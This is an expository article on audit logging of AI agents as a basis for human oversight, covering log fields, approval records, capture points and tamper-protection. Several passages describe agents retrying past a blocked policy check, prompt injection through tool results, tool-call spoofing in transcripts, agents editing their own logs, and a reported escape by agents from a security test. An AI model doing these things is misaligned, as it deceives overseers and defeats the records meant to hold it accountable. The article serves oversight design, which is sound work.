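# Audit logging of AI agents as a basis for human oversight

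## What an audit log of an AI agent is

An audit log of an AI agent is a protected, time-ordered record of what people asked the agent to do, what it read, what it did, under whose authority it acted, and what people decided about it. An organisation keeps one so that somebody other than the operator (the team that runs the agent) can later establish what happened. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it produces text and also takes actions such as editing files, querying databases, sending e-mails and cancelling bookings. People who give an agent a task do not watch every step, and it would save them little time if they did. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that when people stop watching, the work of checking moves into the surrounding software and the records it leaves behind.

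### One run, step by step

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the first instruction to the last action. The model only turns text into more text. The harness, which is the software around the model, does everything else. It gives the model context, carries out its requests and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in enough detail to show where a log would have to attach.

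The run starts with an instruction from a person. The harness, Codex, places other information before it in the model's input: the definitions of the tools that the model may use, a message about which folders it may write to and when it must ask for permission, any standing instructions from the developer or the user, and the current working directory. A log of this step should hold the whole input, along with who gave the instruction, when, and which version of the model received it. A log of the user's instruction alone would leave out most of what the model had to go on, including the permission rules in force.

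The model then produces output, which may begin with a reasoning trace (also called chain of thought), the text a model writes to work through a task before it answers or acts. The rest of the output is either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request to do something outside the model, such as running a command or querying a database. The log records the output as the model produced it, including the tool's name and exact arguments in any tool call.

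The model's request has no effect until the harness carries it out. The harness first checks the request against its permissions and may hold it for an approver, a person who must accept or refuse the proposed action, so the log should also record the decision and who made it. The harness then carries out the call and returns the result (a file's contents, an error message, a customer's record) to the model as new context. Codex gives each call an identifier and repeats it on the result, so a later reader can match the two. The log should record results as carefully as actions, because results are what the agent read, and a hostile instruction hidden in a web page enters the run through them.

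The cycle repeats until the model writes an answer without a tool call. Each time, the model receives the full history again, as GitHub's *The agent loop* explains for the Copilot command-line agent.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a small example in its documentation. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, runs the tests again, and reports in one sentence that it has fixed the bug and all three pass. The user reads that sentence. A reviewer (a person who reads the log to judge an agent's conduct, during or after the run) also needs the five tool calls, because only they show which lines changed, what the second test run printed, and whether the agent repaired the code or merely altered the tests. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds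 of tool calls in response to a single message.

### Dashboards, transcripts and model cards

An organisation that runs agents usually holds several other records already, and the temptation is to call one of them the audit log.

Performance monitoring is the practice closest to audit logging. Engineers use it to see whether a system is running, how fast it responds, what it costs and where it fails. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which that would not be enough. A company's agent queries customer records and sends an e-mail, and the next day the recipient reports that the message disclosed something it should not have. The record shows the query and the e-mail, but omits that the agent first tried to send a different e-mail, a policy check blocked it, the agent tried again with altered content, and a person approved the second attempt.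 Without a record of those events, nobody can tell an ordinary success from a retry that got round the policy.

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal: someone can determine whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible if it did not. Auditability is the property of a system that makes this possible, and auditing is the work of doing it. A dashboard can be excellent for engineers and still omit approvals, the kinds of data involved and the identity of the caller. It may also lack protection against silent changes. An audit log should be tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect later changes to the record even if the design does not prevent them. Nian and colleagues drew their evidence from open-source projects and published work, largely using tools they built themselves, and they acknowledge that commercial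 operators may keep better records in private.

A chat transcript comes closer, since it often includes the tool calls. But the harness maintains it for the model's use, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation nears that limit, the harness compacts it, replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that this may drop specific instructions from early in the conversation, so an instruction an investigator would look for, such as "do not contact the client", could be missing from the transcript. In Codex, compaction replaces the older history with an encrypted item, and the model's reasoning comes back as a readable summary plus encrypted content. When the agent passes work to a sub-agent (a second agent that it starts), only the sub-agent's final response returns to the main conversation. An operator can save the full history before each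 compaction, and Anthropic provides a way to run code that does this, but someone has to set it up.

Model cards describe a model's capabilities, test results and limits at the time of release. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls such documents snapshots and gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable product. When the complaint surfaces months later, the risk team wants to know which version was live at the time, which prompt templates it used and who approved its release. This information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and e-mail threads. A model card doesn't help because it describes the model in general, while the complaint concerns one conversation.

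Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that records approvals and waivers as separate events alongside technical changes. It covers a model's training, deployment and monitoring, but Nian and colleagues observe that it does not record the tool calls, retries and sub-agents within a run. An agent's log has to cover both levels, since understanding the e-mail case requires a record of a retry and understanding the bank case requires a version number. Ojewale and colleagues caution that even then, a trail shows only that one event followed another, not whether the first caused the second.

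### Ledgers, security logs and flight recorders

In accounting, an audit trail is the set of detailed transaction records behind the summary entries in a ledger. An outsider can use it to trace a total back to the receipts. Computer security adapted the idea into a chronological record of who did what on a system. It also added the requirement that ordinary users should not be able to turn off the recording or edit it, which matters a good deal for agents.

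NIST, the US standards agency, issued its *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (SP 800-92) in September 2006. The guide treats logs as infrastructure that an organisation must plan, store, analyse and eventually dispose of. Agents make one of the difficulties it lists much worse, which is that entries pile up faster than anyone can analyse them. NIST published a draft revision in October 2023. According to NIST's *Log Management* page, the revision covers only the planning of log management, and the agency is working through public comments on it.

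A flight recorder preserves what an aircraft's instruments and controls did before an accident, for investigators who were not on board. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed a similar device for robots and other autonomous systems, which would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal status. They argued that investigators would need it to discover why and how a robot caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without it. Prototypes followed, including one for the e-puck robot and one for the MIRO (Robohub, *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box*, 2022). In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) then drafted an open standard for a recorder of sensor data, actuator data and control decisions. This design is closer to an agent's log than any ledger is, because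 the control decisions show some of how the machine came to act.

### How agents strain the older forms

The designer of a log for a payroll program mostly knows in advance which events can occur. But an AI agent's next step depends on the last result, so two runs of the same instruction may take quite different paths. Anthropic notes that when the harness denies a tool call, Claude typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A denied call can therefore lead to steps that nobody planned for, which a fixed list of expected events will miss.

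A second difficulty is that security logs identify actors by their accounts, and an agent that works in a browser often uses its user's own login. The entry for a deleted file then looks the same whether the employee or the agent deleted it. The login may also give the agent access to more than the user authorised. In Shi and DiFranzo's example, an agent told to "Update the project" may be able to open a coworker's records and unrelated messages, although the user never authorised it to touch either. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes a scheme for governing the identities of AI systems that would give every agent its own persistent identifier, put that identifier in every log entry, and name a human owner who answers for the agent.

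An agent may also start other agents. The first person's authority then passes along a delegation chain, the sequence of grants from that person to an agent and on to further agents. Nian and colleagues describe how easily a log can omit part of this chain. In their example, agent A hands a task to agent B, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log names B but not A. If the agents belong to different organisations, there may be no single log of the whole chain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping the trails coherent. Nian and colleagues still consider it an open technical problem to reach one verdict from partial records held by several parties.

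Finally, the log has to contain the information that investigators would otherwise get from interviews. After an error at a bank, they can usually ask the clerk what she was thinking. Codex, however, sends the whole history again with every request so that the model service can process each request independently. If someone asks the model a week later why it sent an e-mail, it will generate new text from whatever part of the record the questioner supplies.

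### Who reads the log

The operator reads the log while the agent is working, mostly to look for signs of trouble and cases that are waiting for a person. Security staff read it then too. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* lists data theft and prompt injection (hostile text that redirects a model) among the threats such logs can reveal. An approver has less time and mainly needs to see the exact change the agent proposes and the records and people it would affect, because a bare "shall I proceed?" gives almost no basis for refusing.

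Internal auditors review the system later and want evidence that does not rest on the operator's word. They look for the permissions and policy versions in force, the decisions people made, and provenance, which is the recorded link from an output or action back to its inputs. Regulators want to know whether the system kept to its intended purpose and legal obligations, which is how Ojewale and colleagues interpret the logging duty in Article 12 of the EU AI Act.

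An agent may cancel a person's booking or change a file she is responsible for, even if she has never used the agent. She needs to learn that the action took place, on whose claimed authority, which organisation is responsible for it and how to have it put right. People who delegate their own affairs to an agent have a related interest, which *Right to History* (2026) describes as the ability to know what happened, prove it to third parties and verify that the agent stayed within authorised bounds.

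These needs conflict because the full record that serves an auditor might show the traveller other people's data, while a summary fit for the traveller would leave the auditor without evidence. Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views for separate readers, each tied to the same action identifier so that an explanation stays linked to the event it explains.

### Oversight before, during and after an action

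Before an agent acts, people oversee it by setting permissions and approving or refusing what it proposes. While it acts, they watch it and can stop it. Afterwards, they establish what happened, repair any damage, hear complaints and change the rules.

A log is most useful for oversight after the fact. It can support oversight during a run only if entries arrive while the run is still going and reach a person or program that can halt it. It helps least before an action, because the action has not been recorded yet. But records of past runs can show an operator which permissions to withdraw, and an approver can consult the record of the current run so far. The log also preserves the time of each approval. This matters because Shi and DiFranzo hold that a confirmation that appears after the payment or the sent message records consent too late. Nian and colleagues note that investigators can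 work only with evidence that was captured and has survived.

European law also separates logging from human oversight. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) distinguishes the AI Act's duty on automatic logs (Article 12(1)) from its duty on effective human oversight of high-risk systems while they are in use (Article 14(1)).

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and governance texts to see whether public documents that describe records of an agent's actions also describe ways for people to control those actions. Histories of what the agent did were clearly present in 37 of them, a checkpoint before a consequential action in 6, and a way for people to challenge an action in 1. One person classified the documents, the sample favoured detailed ones, and controls that a company had not disclosed could not be counted. The figures therefore measure what outsiders can see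 and are weak evidence of how common the controls are in practice.

*Right to History* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that academia and industry have built the policy layer and neglected the evidence layer. The two positions are more compatible than they first appear, because Shi and DiFranzo count any explicit history of events as a trace, while *Right to History* requires a persistent, tamper-evident record that outsiders can verify independently. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any protection of that kind. So although many agents leave traces, far fewer seem to leave a record that outsiders could rely on in a dispute with the organisation that kept it.

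The value of an audit log depends on what a reader can reconstruct from it and on whether oversight of the agent is substantive or nominal. Oversight is substantive when a competent person has the information, time and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. Nominal oversight exists on paper but has no effect when the agent is wrong. A log detailed enough to support reconstruction or oversight will often contain personal data about the people the agent dealt with, which raises the question of whether it complies with privacy law.

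## Deciding what the record must contain

ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication for people who handle electronic evidence, points out that the teams who set recording and retention policies decide years in advance which questions a record can answer. It therefore makes sense to write down the questions first and derive the log's fields from them.

*Responsible generation and evaluation of agentic AI*, a conference paper on evidence from single runs, offers a starting list. An evaluator who did not watch the run should be able to retrace the agent's actions and the evidence behind them, see which controls were on, and identify where people exercised judgement. If an agent sent an e-mail that disclosed something it should not have, a reviewer would ask which customer records the agent had read before writing it, whether the policy check that blocked the first draft also ran on the second, and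 what the approver saw on screen when they approved it.

It is easy to write a general question and wrongly assume that the record answers it. In *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, Solozobov (2026) describes a common problem in which agents produce evidence at scale, but that evidence is insufficient to answer an outsider's specific question about a particular decision. A designer can guard against this by phrasing each question as a yes-or-no question about particular events, then naming the fields needed to answer it.

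### What it takes to settle a question of fact

Janssen's technical report *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (July 2026) turns that exercise into a formal criterion. It covers questions of the form "Did an event of type X, in legal category C, stand in relation R to an event of type Y?" A record is sufficient to answer such a question if some procedure can return the correct yes or no from the record alone. No procedure can do this if two situations with different correct answers would leave identical records.

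Janssen concludes that the record must contain, explicitly or in some equivalent form, a typing and a relation. The typing labels the event with the category that matters (this file held health data, this address lies outside the company). The relation is the one on which the answer depends (this message derived from that file, this permission was still valid when the agent used it). He tests this criterion on four questions, each time against a bare action log that records only what happened, when, and whether the system permitted it. For example, an entry might state that the agent sent an e-mail at 14:02 and that the permission check passed.

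To show whether protected data left the controlled environment, the log needs to record the category of the data and the type of channel used to send it. Without these fields, an e-mail's log entry would be the same whether the message contained a diagnosis or a lunch menu, and whether it went to the next office or to another company.

The record must show whether anyone had the authority to stop an action at the moment it happened, and how long they had to do so, whether ten minutes or half a second. Without both facts, a log entry can show that an e-mail went out but not whether a human was able to intervene.

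Reviewers may need to determine from the record whether an information barrier held. Financial firms keep such barriers between staff who know about confidential deals and staff who trade. In Janssen's scenario, agent A is allowed to read a room of documents about a deal, and agent B is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. Each agent does only what its permissions allow, so no single entry shows a violation. The barrier is breached if information that A read ends up in a message that B sent. Reviewers can establish this only if the record links the read to the send and labels both.

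The record needs to show whether delegated authority was valid when the agent used it. A passed check is weak evidence of this, because a manager may have withdrawn the grant a minute earlier while the checking software still held an old copy. The record should therefore include the grant, its scope, any withdrawal and the times of each. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats the ability to reconstruct this chain of authority as a legal obligation for some high-risk systems.

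The barrier question is the hardest of the four for language models. In its strict version, which computer scientists call noninterference, the question is whether B's messages would have been the same whatever the deal room contained. Answering it requires comparing runs, which an outside observer generally cannot do from the log of one run. The practical version is taint tracking, in which software marks information at its source and carries the mark along whenever it copies or transforms that information. With these marks, a single log can be enough to answer the question. But Janssen lists places where the mark gets lost, including opaque tools, summaries, a person copying from one screen to another, and the inside of the model.

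That last exception covers nearly everything an agent reads, because nearly all of it passes through the model. A harness can record that the deal document was in the model's input when the model wrote the message, but not that the message drew on the document. The accurate way to record the relation is therefore often "the model had this in its input", and a reviewer who wants to know more has to compare the two texts.

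Janssen claims that typing and relation are necessary but not sufficient. Someone may label events falsely or leave out awkward ones, and even a legible record doesn't help oversight if the intervention comes too late. He also leaves aside fairness, robustness and explainability, which concern patterns over many cases rather than single events.

Janssen's argument works for the bare log he describes, but many harnesses record more than that. If the log holds the full text of the e-mail, a reader can see the diagnosis without any label. Janssen raises a similar objection himself, that the criterion may be trivial if deployed records already include typing and relation.

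He has designed an experiment to find out. Three panels of practitioners in data protection, audit and related work would judge the same cases and answer yes, no or "cannot determine". The first panel would get events, times and permission decisions, the second would get those plus a provenance graph, and the third would get the fully typed and linked record. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions that depend on a relation, the criterion would be false or trivial. The July version reports no results, with recruitment still pending, and none seem to have appeared since. No panel would get a complete transcript, so even if the typed record clearly did best, the experiment wouldn't show how well people would do with a transcript.

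A transcript may well help with the contents of an e-mail, but it will not help much with the second and fourth questions, because a person's power to intervene and the current state of a permission may never appear in the text that passes through the model.

### The fields

No settled standard specifies which fields an agent's log should contain. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, had still not been published when ComplexDiscovery covered it in 2026. Janssen's *A Supervisory-Evidence Ontology for Agentic AI under EU Law* (2026) offers a vocabulary for typed evidence, but it is a working paper, and he calls the vocabulary an existence proof rather than a validated instrument.

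Two published lists are concrete enough to build from. *Agentic process evidence*, by two authors at the software company JFrog, defines the fields of two records. The first is a session log, which covers one run. The second is a signed statement that ties one or more runs to their outcome, such as a change to a codebase or a closed support ticket. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), lists 19 common attributes of a record in its non-binding guide to record-keeping under the EU AI Act. The table compares the two lists with what the reviewer's questions require.

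| Field | Question it helps to answer | *Agentic process evidence* | AESIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Identity and authority* | | | |
| Run identifier and parent run | Which run was this, and did another agent start it? | Run mandatory, parent optional | Record identifier; relationships with other records |
| Instructing person; the agent's own identifier | Who acted, and for whom? | Accountable owner mandatory; agent identifier optional | User or system that logged the event |
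| Grant of authority, with scope, start, end and withdrawal | Was the authority valid at the moment of use? | None | Authorisation information, without its history |
| *Model, prompt and configuration versions* | | | |
| Harness name and version | Which software enforced the permissions? | Mandatory | None specific to a harness |
| Model requested and model used | Which model produced the output? | Both optional | Model, version and configuration parameters |
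| Prompt template, standing instructions and policy versions | Which rules were in force? | Prompt as an event; policies and guidelines optional | Configuration parameters only |
| Deployment identifier | Which release was this, and who approved it? | None | None |
| *Inputs with provenance* | | | |
| Content read, or a reference to it | What did the agent have to go on? | Tool results | Input data |
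| Source of the content | Could an outsider have written it? | Tool arguments; location of context files | Source of the input data |
| Category of data | Was this protected data? | None | Type of input data |
| Link from input to output | Could this message derive from that file? | Links runs to an outcome, but not inputs to outputs within a run | Relationships between records |
| *Actions and results* | | | |
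| Tool, exact arguments and time | What did the agent ask for? | An event before each call | Actions with date and time |
| Result and lasting effect | What changed? | An event after each call; fingerprints of files | Outputs |
| Destination, inside or outside the organisation | Did anything cross a boundary? | None | None |
| Refusals, with the rule applied and any retry | Did the agent get round a control? | No such event listed, though the list is open | Alerts; attempts at unauthorised access |
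| *Human events* | | | |
| Decision, person and time | Who approved, changed or refused this? | Reviewers' logins, optional | None in the general list |
| What the approver saw, and for how long | Could they have judged it? | None | None |
| Proposed and final versions of the action | What did they change? | None | None |
| Owner of the final decision | Who answers for the outcome? | Owner, mandatory | None in the general list |

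The lists differ mostly because they were written for different kinds of system. AESIA's list is meant for AI systems in general, but its attributes, which include model version, input data and its source, quality metrics, and memory and processor use, suit a system that takes an input and returns a score. It has no separate entry for a tool call. *Agentic process evidence* starts from the tool calls and gives each event an identifier, a kind and a time. It lets a log omit the model. When the log includes the model, it records the requested model separately from the one that ran, which is useful if a product name can point to different versions over time.

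AESIA also includes a catch-all for anything else the record needs to serve as evidence. That is sensible in guidance, but it leaves the designer with the difficult task of deciding what else is needed. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the AI Act, has a shorter list of six mandatory fields (system ID, timestamp, input reference, output, operator ID and risk flags). A record with only those six fields would answer none of Janssen's questions.

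The record should cover refused actions in more detail than either list does. *Agentic process evidence* uses one event for a tool call and another for its result. A blocked call could therefore appear as a request with no result, as could a call interrupted by a crash. Implementers should add a refusal event that names the rule and its version. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) cites a demanding model for this, the Faramesh framework, which counts a decision record as complete only if it captures the exact action in a standard form, the policy version applied, and a digest (a short fingerprint computed from data) of the system's state at that moment.

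The same work adds a requirement to record which systems contributed to a decision and how their outputs were combined, which was absent from all the sources it examined. If a fraud-scoring system, a permission service and a model together produce a refusal, each may log its own part correctly without there being any record of how their outputs led to the refusal.

### What the approver saw, and what the answer meant

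Most schemes record little more about human approval than who gave it and what they decided. *Traccia* (2026) describes a platform that stores the decision, the reviewer's identity and any comments, and presents this as implementing the AI Act's oversight requirement. An OWASP security standard quoted in *Agentic process evidence* calls for the approver's identity, the time, the parameters of the action and the outcome. These records are enough to prove that somebody responded, but not to judge whether the response was worth anything.

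*Agentic process evidence* gives two worked examples of records that leave human oversight unclear. In one, a developer works with a coding agent, and the same e-mail address appears as both owner and reviewer. The statement has no field for when she reviewed the change or what she looked at. In the other, a support agent applies a 14-day refund policy and denies a customer a refund, all within 17 seconds. No reviewer is listed, and the accountable owner is a shared address for the support platform. Both examples are illustrative and don't come from a real deployment, but a log that followed the second would give the customer an address for complaints without identifying any person who made the decision.

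A useful log entry for a human approval would preserve the exact text or screen the approver was shown, including anything the interface had collapsed, and note whether the agent wrote the summary. A person who saw "send the update to the client" approved something different from a person who saw the list of attachments.

The log needs to record at least when the request appeared and when the person answered. It also helps to record what would have happened without an answer, because a request that is refused by default is a much stronger control than one that is approved by default. Together, these entries supply the intervention window in Janssen's second question. Short response times are more informative than long ones. Approving a forty-page contract in four seconds is good evidence that nobody read it, but taking forty minutes is little evidence that someone did, because the approver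 may have been away.

If the approver changed the action, the log should keep both the proposed and final versions. Otherwise reviewers can't separate the agent's work from the correction, or distinguish an approver who fixed a bad proposal from one who approved a good one with little scrutiny.

The record also needs to show what a person's answer meant. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), a protocol for labelling the steps in agents' traces, uses one label for customers' replies that supply a missing value, choose between options, ratify something or authorise a pending change, because the trace often contains nothing that distinguishes them. It warns that the label cannot establish that the customer gave explicit authorisation. Nobody can reliably recover the distinction afterwards, but the harness has the information when it asks the question and can record in the event whether it is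 requesting a preference or permission.

A log must also name whoever owned the final decision, who may not be the approver. A person may be able to refuse an action but not to stop it once it has begun. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording, for each role an organisation calls accountable, what information people in that role cannot access and the point after which they can no longer intervene effectively.

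Real systems may not record even the overseer's name. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing language-model applications, partly to debug its product and partly to meet the AI Act's logging duty. The installation tracks use by customer organisation and does not identify the individual overseer. To identify overseers, the company would have to change how users log in and how it records them, which might raise privacy objections. This is only one company, but the gap has a common enough cause, which is that the tool is ordinarily used to help developers find errors.

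*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, builds a whole schema around the human side. It starts from the claim that many consequential failures come from breakdowns between people and systems, and that a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors will miss them. The schema has six elements:

- authority transitions, where control passes between a person and the system
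- the system's declared role beside its observed role
- oversight checkpoints
- repair episodes, in which somebody tries to put a misunderstanding or error right
- grounding signals, which indicate what an answer rested on
- ownership of the final decision

The paper illustrates the schema with an invented hiring workflow and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia. According to *The agent-handoff failure mode Air Canada paid $650 to document publicly* (Jankowski, 2025), the airline's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement fare retroactively, which contradicted the airline's published policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot's statements did not bind it. The tribunal awarded the customer roughly $650.

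A conventional log could accurately record the chatbot's words, the time and the model version, and still leave the airline unable to explain the failure. A grounding signal would show whether the answer drew on the published fare policy or on no source. The role fields would record both what the airline meant the chatbot to do and what it was doing, which was telling customers what refunds they could have. A repair episode would show whether anyone noticed the contradiction and tried to correct it, and the ownership field would name the person or team responsible for such promises.

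*Moffatt* is a limited example because whether a chatbot's words bind an airline is a legal question, which no extra field in the record would have answered. The chatbot also only produced text, so the case is weak evidence about tool calls. Neither illustration tests whether reviewers with the schema reach better findings than reviewers without it. Still, the elements identify facts that the two lists in the table mostly lack, and *Moffatt* shows that a dispute may be about what the organisation allowed the system to do, long before the conversation began.

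### Decisions made before the run

A complete log of one run can omit the cause of a failure. Ojewale and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical health system that deploys NoteAssist, a language model that drafts visit summaries and follow-up plans. Clinical leaders review the evaluation reports and approve a limited rollout in adult primary care, on the understanding that clinicians will check and edit every draft. Several months later, the patient safety office notices a cluster of late follow-ups on abnormal test results. Clinicians had used NoteAssist in many of these cases.

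A single visit's log might contain the draft and the note the clinician signed. To explain a cluster, the safety team needs to know which version was running during the affected visits and whether anyone had changed the template for follow-up plans. It also needs to know who approved the expansion beyond the early adopters, and what risk assessment they based that decision on.

Ojewale and colleagues therefore want an audit trail that covers the system from the selection of a base model through adaptation, evaluation and deployment to daily operation. They treat prompts, document indexes, tool definitions and safety policies as versioned assets, so each change has an author and a date. The trail also includes incidents, who assessed them and what the assessors decided.

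Alongside these technical events, they propose recording three kinds of human decision. An approval authorises a dataset, a release or a wider rollout. A waiver permits a departure from a standard control for a stated time or within a stated scope. In an attestation, somebody vouches for a claim, for instance that an evaluation was complete. Each entry includes the decision owner, the reasons, the models or deployments covered, any conditions, and references to the supporting documents.

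Waivers are probably the most valuable of these, because without them an authorised exception looks the same as a breach. Suppose the health system had let one clinic skip the mandatory follow-up section for a month. Without the waiver, a reviewer would see only that the section was missing and could not check whether the clinic restored it on time.

Shared identifiers link the two levels of record. Every event in the proposed trail carries identifiers for its model, dataset and deployment. If each run also stores its deployment identifier, a reviewer can trace a late follow-up to the release that produced it and to the person who approved that release. Rules can also use these links. For example, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a profile for high-risk systems might require an approval event before any deployment event, so that a missing approval shows up as an error.

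Their own treatment of NoteAssist leaves a gap, however. They say the safety team needs to know how often clinicians accepted drafts with minimal edits. Yet when they return to the case to show what the trail would contain, they include whether the hospital required clinicians to review drafts but not whether clinicians did. They do ask in general terms for links between outputs and the decisions people made with them. But only an event for each signed note, with the draft and final text or a measure of the difference, would show whether clinicians followed the policy.

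Ojewale and colleagues built a small software library to show that ordinary development tools can emit these events, and that risk staff can add approvals and waivers without touching the application's code. This makes the design feasible. They leave it to future studies to test whether investigators would find answers faster.

### Log everything, or log by purpose

*Agentic process evidence* argues that the session log should be as complete as the harness can make it, including prompts, reasoning, replies, and tool calls with their arguments and results. There is good reason for this, since an agent's steps are hard to predict and nobody can go back and record an event that the harness did not log. If a tool turns out months later to have been compromised, an organisation with full logs can search for every run that used it.

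AESIA recommends that an organisation first identify why it needs a record, then set objectives, define the scope, design the fields and name the people responsible, partly to avoid collecting irrelevant information. It gives the example of a log for detecting danger to patients who use an insulin delivery system. The log is short, and nearly every item has a clear purpose. It records the time, type and amount of each dose, glucose levels before and after, alerts, interactions with other treatments, and events such as a change in the prescribed dose.

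The insulin example also shows the method's weakness, which is that a log designed for a purpose can omit information the designer didn't think to include. AESIA presents the example under human oversight, yet none of the suggested fields is specifically for recording whether anyone saw an alert or what they did about it.

Shi and DiFranzo nevertheless reject full retention as a solution. A tool history may show that the agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient, which policy permitted the action, or who can retract it. Full retention also exposes credentials, private records and details of employees' work to developers and auditors who do not need them. Janssen makes a related prediction, so far untested, that logging more data without typing it or recording how it is related will bring diminishing returns in answering the remaining questions.

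Much of the disagreement goes away once one asks which facts a reader could work out later. A reader can tell whether a message contained health data if its text survives. But the transcript largely omits whether the approver could still have stopped the message, what their screen displayed, and whether a grant was in force. An organisation that keeps every word the model read and wrote may still lose all of these facts. They take up little space compared with transcripts, so the designer should specify them according to their purpose and record them at the time of every consequential action.

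A divided record seems better for the bulky and sensitive content. Ojewale and colleagues propose that the main trail hold fingerprints and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller logs under stricter access. *Agentic process evidence* likewise notes that its signed statement keeps its information if somebody later deletes or amends the underlying log, perhaps for legal reasons. However, once the text is deleted, a fingerprint can confirm that a copy from elsewhere is genuine, but nobody can recover the text from the fingerprint. Any label such as "health data" or "sent outside the company" therefore has to be correct before the deletion.

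The designer also needs to revisit the list over time. AESIA advises organisations to repeat the design process regularly, because a change in the system's context changes its risks and hence the records it needs. With agents, that change can be as small as one new tool. For example, an agent that can only read a calendar needs no field for outside recipients, but it needs one once it can send invitations.

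## Capturing the events and protecting the record

After a designer chooses the log's fields, software has to fill them in while the agent runs, and readers need a way to detect later changes to the log. The events the log can contain depend largely on where that software attaches to the agent.

### Four places to record a run

*Agentic process evidence* describes three ways to attach a recorder. The first is to use hooks, which make the harness run extra code when a certain event occurs, such as a new prompt, a tool call or a reply. That code can write the event to a log. The second is to copy the transcript that the harness already keeps. The third is to use a proxy, a program on the network path between the harness and the model or its tools, which records whatever passes through it and works even if the harness has no hooks. The systems the agent acts on, such as a mail server or a booking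 service, are a fourth source of records, since most of them keep their own logs.

| Capture point | What it records well | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks in the harness | Prompts, exact tool calls, permission decisions and approvals | Events for which the harness has no hook; what a program does after the agent starts it |
| The harness's transcript | The conversation in order, including tool results | Text that the harness has summarised away or rolled back; decisions that never entered the conversation |
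| Proxy on model and tool traffic | The full input and output of every request that passes through it | Traffic that takes another route; approvals and refusals inside the harness |
| Logs of the systems acted upon | The request as it arrived, and its effect | The instruction and inputs behind it; calls that the harness blocked; often, whether the agent or its user was acting |

Suppose a coding agent runs a script that uploads a file to an outside server. A hook records the command that started the script, and the transcript adds the script's printed output. The proxy also records that output on its way to the model, but it misses the upload because the script opened its own connection. The outside server probably logged the upload, though its owner would have to share the entry.

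*Agentic process evidence* warns against treating a missing log as a clean one, since a run that never reached the recorder leaves no log. This mistake is easy to build into software. GitHub, for example, accepts a code change when a required check reports that it was skipped, so a check that finds agent logs missing has to report a failure rather than a skip.

Hooks are usually the best main source, because approvals and refusals happen inside the harness and may appear nowhere else. They still need a second source, partly because of what the agent itself can do.

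### Keeping the agent away from its own log

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a design in which the harness writes each record and appends it to a store that the agent cannot modify. The paper rejects giving the agent a tool to log its own work, because a model's account of what it read or why it acted may be inaccurate.

The text of a transcript can also mislead. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agentic process evidence* cites an independent review that found tool-call spoofing in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Log entries should therefore come from the harness, which can record the calls it actually carried out, and not from a later reading of the conversation. Shah and Kathrotia report a similar weakness from a study of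 replayed runs. Once an attacker planted a single line of text, a simple check on where content came from missed most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to the call that produced it fixed the problem.

Access to the log store must also require credentials that the agent lacks. A coding agent with a command line can typically edit any file its user can edit, which may include the transcript and the hook settings. If the recorder signs its entries, the agent may also be able to access the signing key. *Agentic process evidence* therefore keeps both the store and the key away from every tool the agent can call.

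The two papers disagree about how far to trust the harness. Shah and Kathrotia assume that an attacker cannot modify it. *Agentic process evidence* assumes that a compromised agent could influence it, and has a separate system decide whether to accept the agent's work. The second assumption is safer on a developer's laptop, but the first is reasonable if the harness runs on a server while the agent's tools run in a separate, restricted environment. Even then, an attacker might get the agent to use an unlogged channel or flood the harness with events. Shah and Kathrotia consider both problems open.

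The timing of an entry also matters, because a record written after an action cannot show that a policy check came before it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format that requires a decision to refuse an action or refer it to a person to be recorded before anything happens. For high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, the format also requires one record before any action that changes something outside the agent and another of the result. If the agent crashes between the two, the first record survives, so an investigator knows that the action may have gone ahead.

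Sharif lets agents with little or no verified identity write their own records, provided they declare that they do so. For agents with stronger identity verification, Sharif recommends an independent recorder, arguing that it has no incentive to omit or alter anything. That is true of the agent's mistakes, but the company that operates the agent often operates the recorder too, and it may have reason to remove an embarrassing entry.

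### Comparing two independent logs

A second log, kept by somebody else, can expose gaps in the first. Suppose the harness recorded 12 calls from an agent to a calendar service in one afternoon, and the service recorded 13 requests under that agent's credentials. After matching them, a reviewer finds 11 pairs, one call that appears only in the harness's log, and two requests that appear only in the service's.

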